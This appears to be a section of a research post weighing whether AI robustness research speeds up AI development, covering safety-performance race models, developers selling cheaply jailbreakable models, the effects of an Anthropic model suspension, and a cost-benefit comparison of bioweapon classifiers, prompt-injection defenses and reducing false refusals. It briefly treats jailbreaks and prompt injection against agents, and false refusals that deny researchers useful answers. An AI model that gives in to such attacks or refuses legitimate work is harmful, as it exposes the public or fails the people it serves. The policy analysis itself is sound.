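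Competition can strengthen the effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model, developed by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, in which companies choose between safety and performance. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every company. Each company could keep its performance the same and be safer, or accept the old level of risk and build a more powerful system. If its rivals build more powerful systems, it will lose customers unless it does the same. Competition can therefore cancel the whole safety gain. Total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that probably don't hold in practice.

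The exception is a company that already gets as much performance as it practically can. It can't trade extra safety for more performance, so any improvement in safety lowers the risk. Safety research may therefore do the most good at companies that care least about safety, provided they adopt it. At a more careful company, a small improvement may only lead the company to take more risk, so making the product safer may require a large one.

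Two studies of races suggest different answers about who takes the risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a mathematical model of rival states. In the model, the weaker side doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker side is not very capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. If AI companies behave like those participants, a defense that puts one developer ahead could make its rivals more reckless.

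Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* starts from the more favorable assumption that a developer is willing to give up a certain amount of usefulness for safety, which the post calls its safety budget. Better safety technology then provides more safety for the same sacrifice. For example, a developer willing to spend 5% more on computation could not have run Anthropic's classifiers on all its traffic when they added 23.7%. Now that they add about 1%, the developer can run them and has 4% left for other protections.

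Whether cheaper defenses make AI safer thus depends on whether developers spend the savings on safety or performance. Anthropic seems to have spent on both with Fable 5, which was much more powerful than its earlier public models but also had the largest safety margin. More money doesn't necessarily reduce safety either. Redwood Research expects a developer to spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, if further capability brings diminishing returns. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper compute can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with compute.

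The Redwood model fails when a developer adds safeguards mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff, because the measures that satisfy them may not be the ones that reduce risk most efficiently. The classifier that Anthropic trained during the Fable 5 suspension may be an example, since by the company's account the jailbreak it blocked gave attackers very little help.

Customers can also offset a better defense by taking larger risks. For the bank's payment agent, cutting the attack success rate from 10% to 1% lowered the expected loss from $10 to $1 per payment. But if the bank lets the agent make payments ten times as large, the loss from a successful attack could rise from $100,000 to $1 million, which would bring the expected loss back to $10. The bank presumably gains from the larger payments, so this may be a sensible choice. The defense has then made the agent more useful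 and successful attacks rarer, but hasn't reduced the bank's expected loss per payment.

### Whether weak defenses would slow the industry

These models assume that developers would hold back releases if their systems were less safe, but some already don't. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were sold even though testers could jailbreak them cheaply, and OpenAI launched an AI browser while calling prompt injection an unsolved problem. Better defenses at such developers would prevent misuse without leading to earlier releases.

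Withholding a defense would also mainly slow the developers that care about safety. In Gan's model, when one developer slows on its own, its rivals slow only partly, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to all developers. A developer that waited for a better classifier would lose customers to less careful competitors.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues against safety research without regulation because only cautious companies will adopt optional safeguards, which slow them down and let reckless companies overtake them. This is almost the opposite of the deployment argument, in which safeguards help the company that adopts them. The objection applies to expensive defenses, such as safeguards that require 30 days of data retention and drive customers away. Research that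 makes defenses cheaper and more precise would reduce the handicap, so a person who accepts the paper's argument has a reason to support some robustness research.

Recent events offer little support for another possible reason to withhold defenses, the hope that a serious incident might persuade governments or investors to slow the industry down. The US government took Anthropic's most powerful models off the market in June 2026, yet the company's annual revenue rate passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), up from $47 billion in May. It reached about $81 billion in October, and in November investors bought shares at a price above the range the company had first proposed.

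The suspension was not a disaster, though, and nobody was known to have been hurt. A jailbroken model that helped start a pandemic might lead to much stricter rules. But anyone who counts those rules as a benefit of weak defenses also has to count the deaths as a harm, and the rules might come too late or address the wrong problem.

### Three robustness projects compared

The formula gives different results for different kinds of robustness research. The following comparison assumes that each project brings a defense forward by 61 days, revenue pays for half of training compute, and the response to compute is 0.4. The shares of revenue are guesses.

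| Project | Revenue that depends on it | Days gained | Who is mainly protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | 5% | 0.6 | The public |
| Resisting prompt injection | 10% | 1.2 | Buyers and their customers |
| Reducing false refusals | 2% | 0.2 | Nobody, at a fixed detection rate |

A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons affects revenue mostly when the developer would delay a release without it. The 5% figure is an assumed 25% chance of such a delay multiplied by the new model's assumed 20% share of revenue.

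Suppose the classifier lowers the chance of a catastrophic biological attack by 1 in 10,000 per year. Over 61 days, it lowers the chance by about 1 in 60,000, or 1 in 37,000 for each day of acceleration. In Gan's pessimistic scenario, a day of acceleration adds about a 1 in 1,500 chance of catastrophe, so the research does about 25 times as much harm as good. If delay is worth a hundredth as much, the research does about four times as much good as harm. Both results count the attack and the catastrophe in the scenario as equally bad, which favors the classifier because most biological attacks would leave many more survivors.

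Work on prompt injection probably accelerates AI the most, because buyers want to give agents more authority and these attacks are one obstacle. Most of the protection goes to businesses that would pay for it, and developers know this, so an outside researcher is likely to save less than 61 days. That reduces both the acceleration and the protection. The project looks better if attacks on agents start to harm people who never chose to use one, as self-spreading malicious emails would.

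Reducing false refusals adds the least acceleration but prevents no misuse if the developer keeps the same detection rate, so it would rank last by ratio of safety to acceleration. Someone who looks at total harm, as Christiano recommends, might still not object to a fraction of a day of acceleration, especially since biologists and security researchers would get answers they need for useful work. The project can prevent misuse if the developer uses the more precise classifier to set a stricter threshold.
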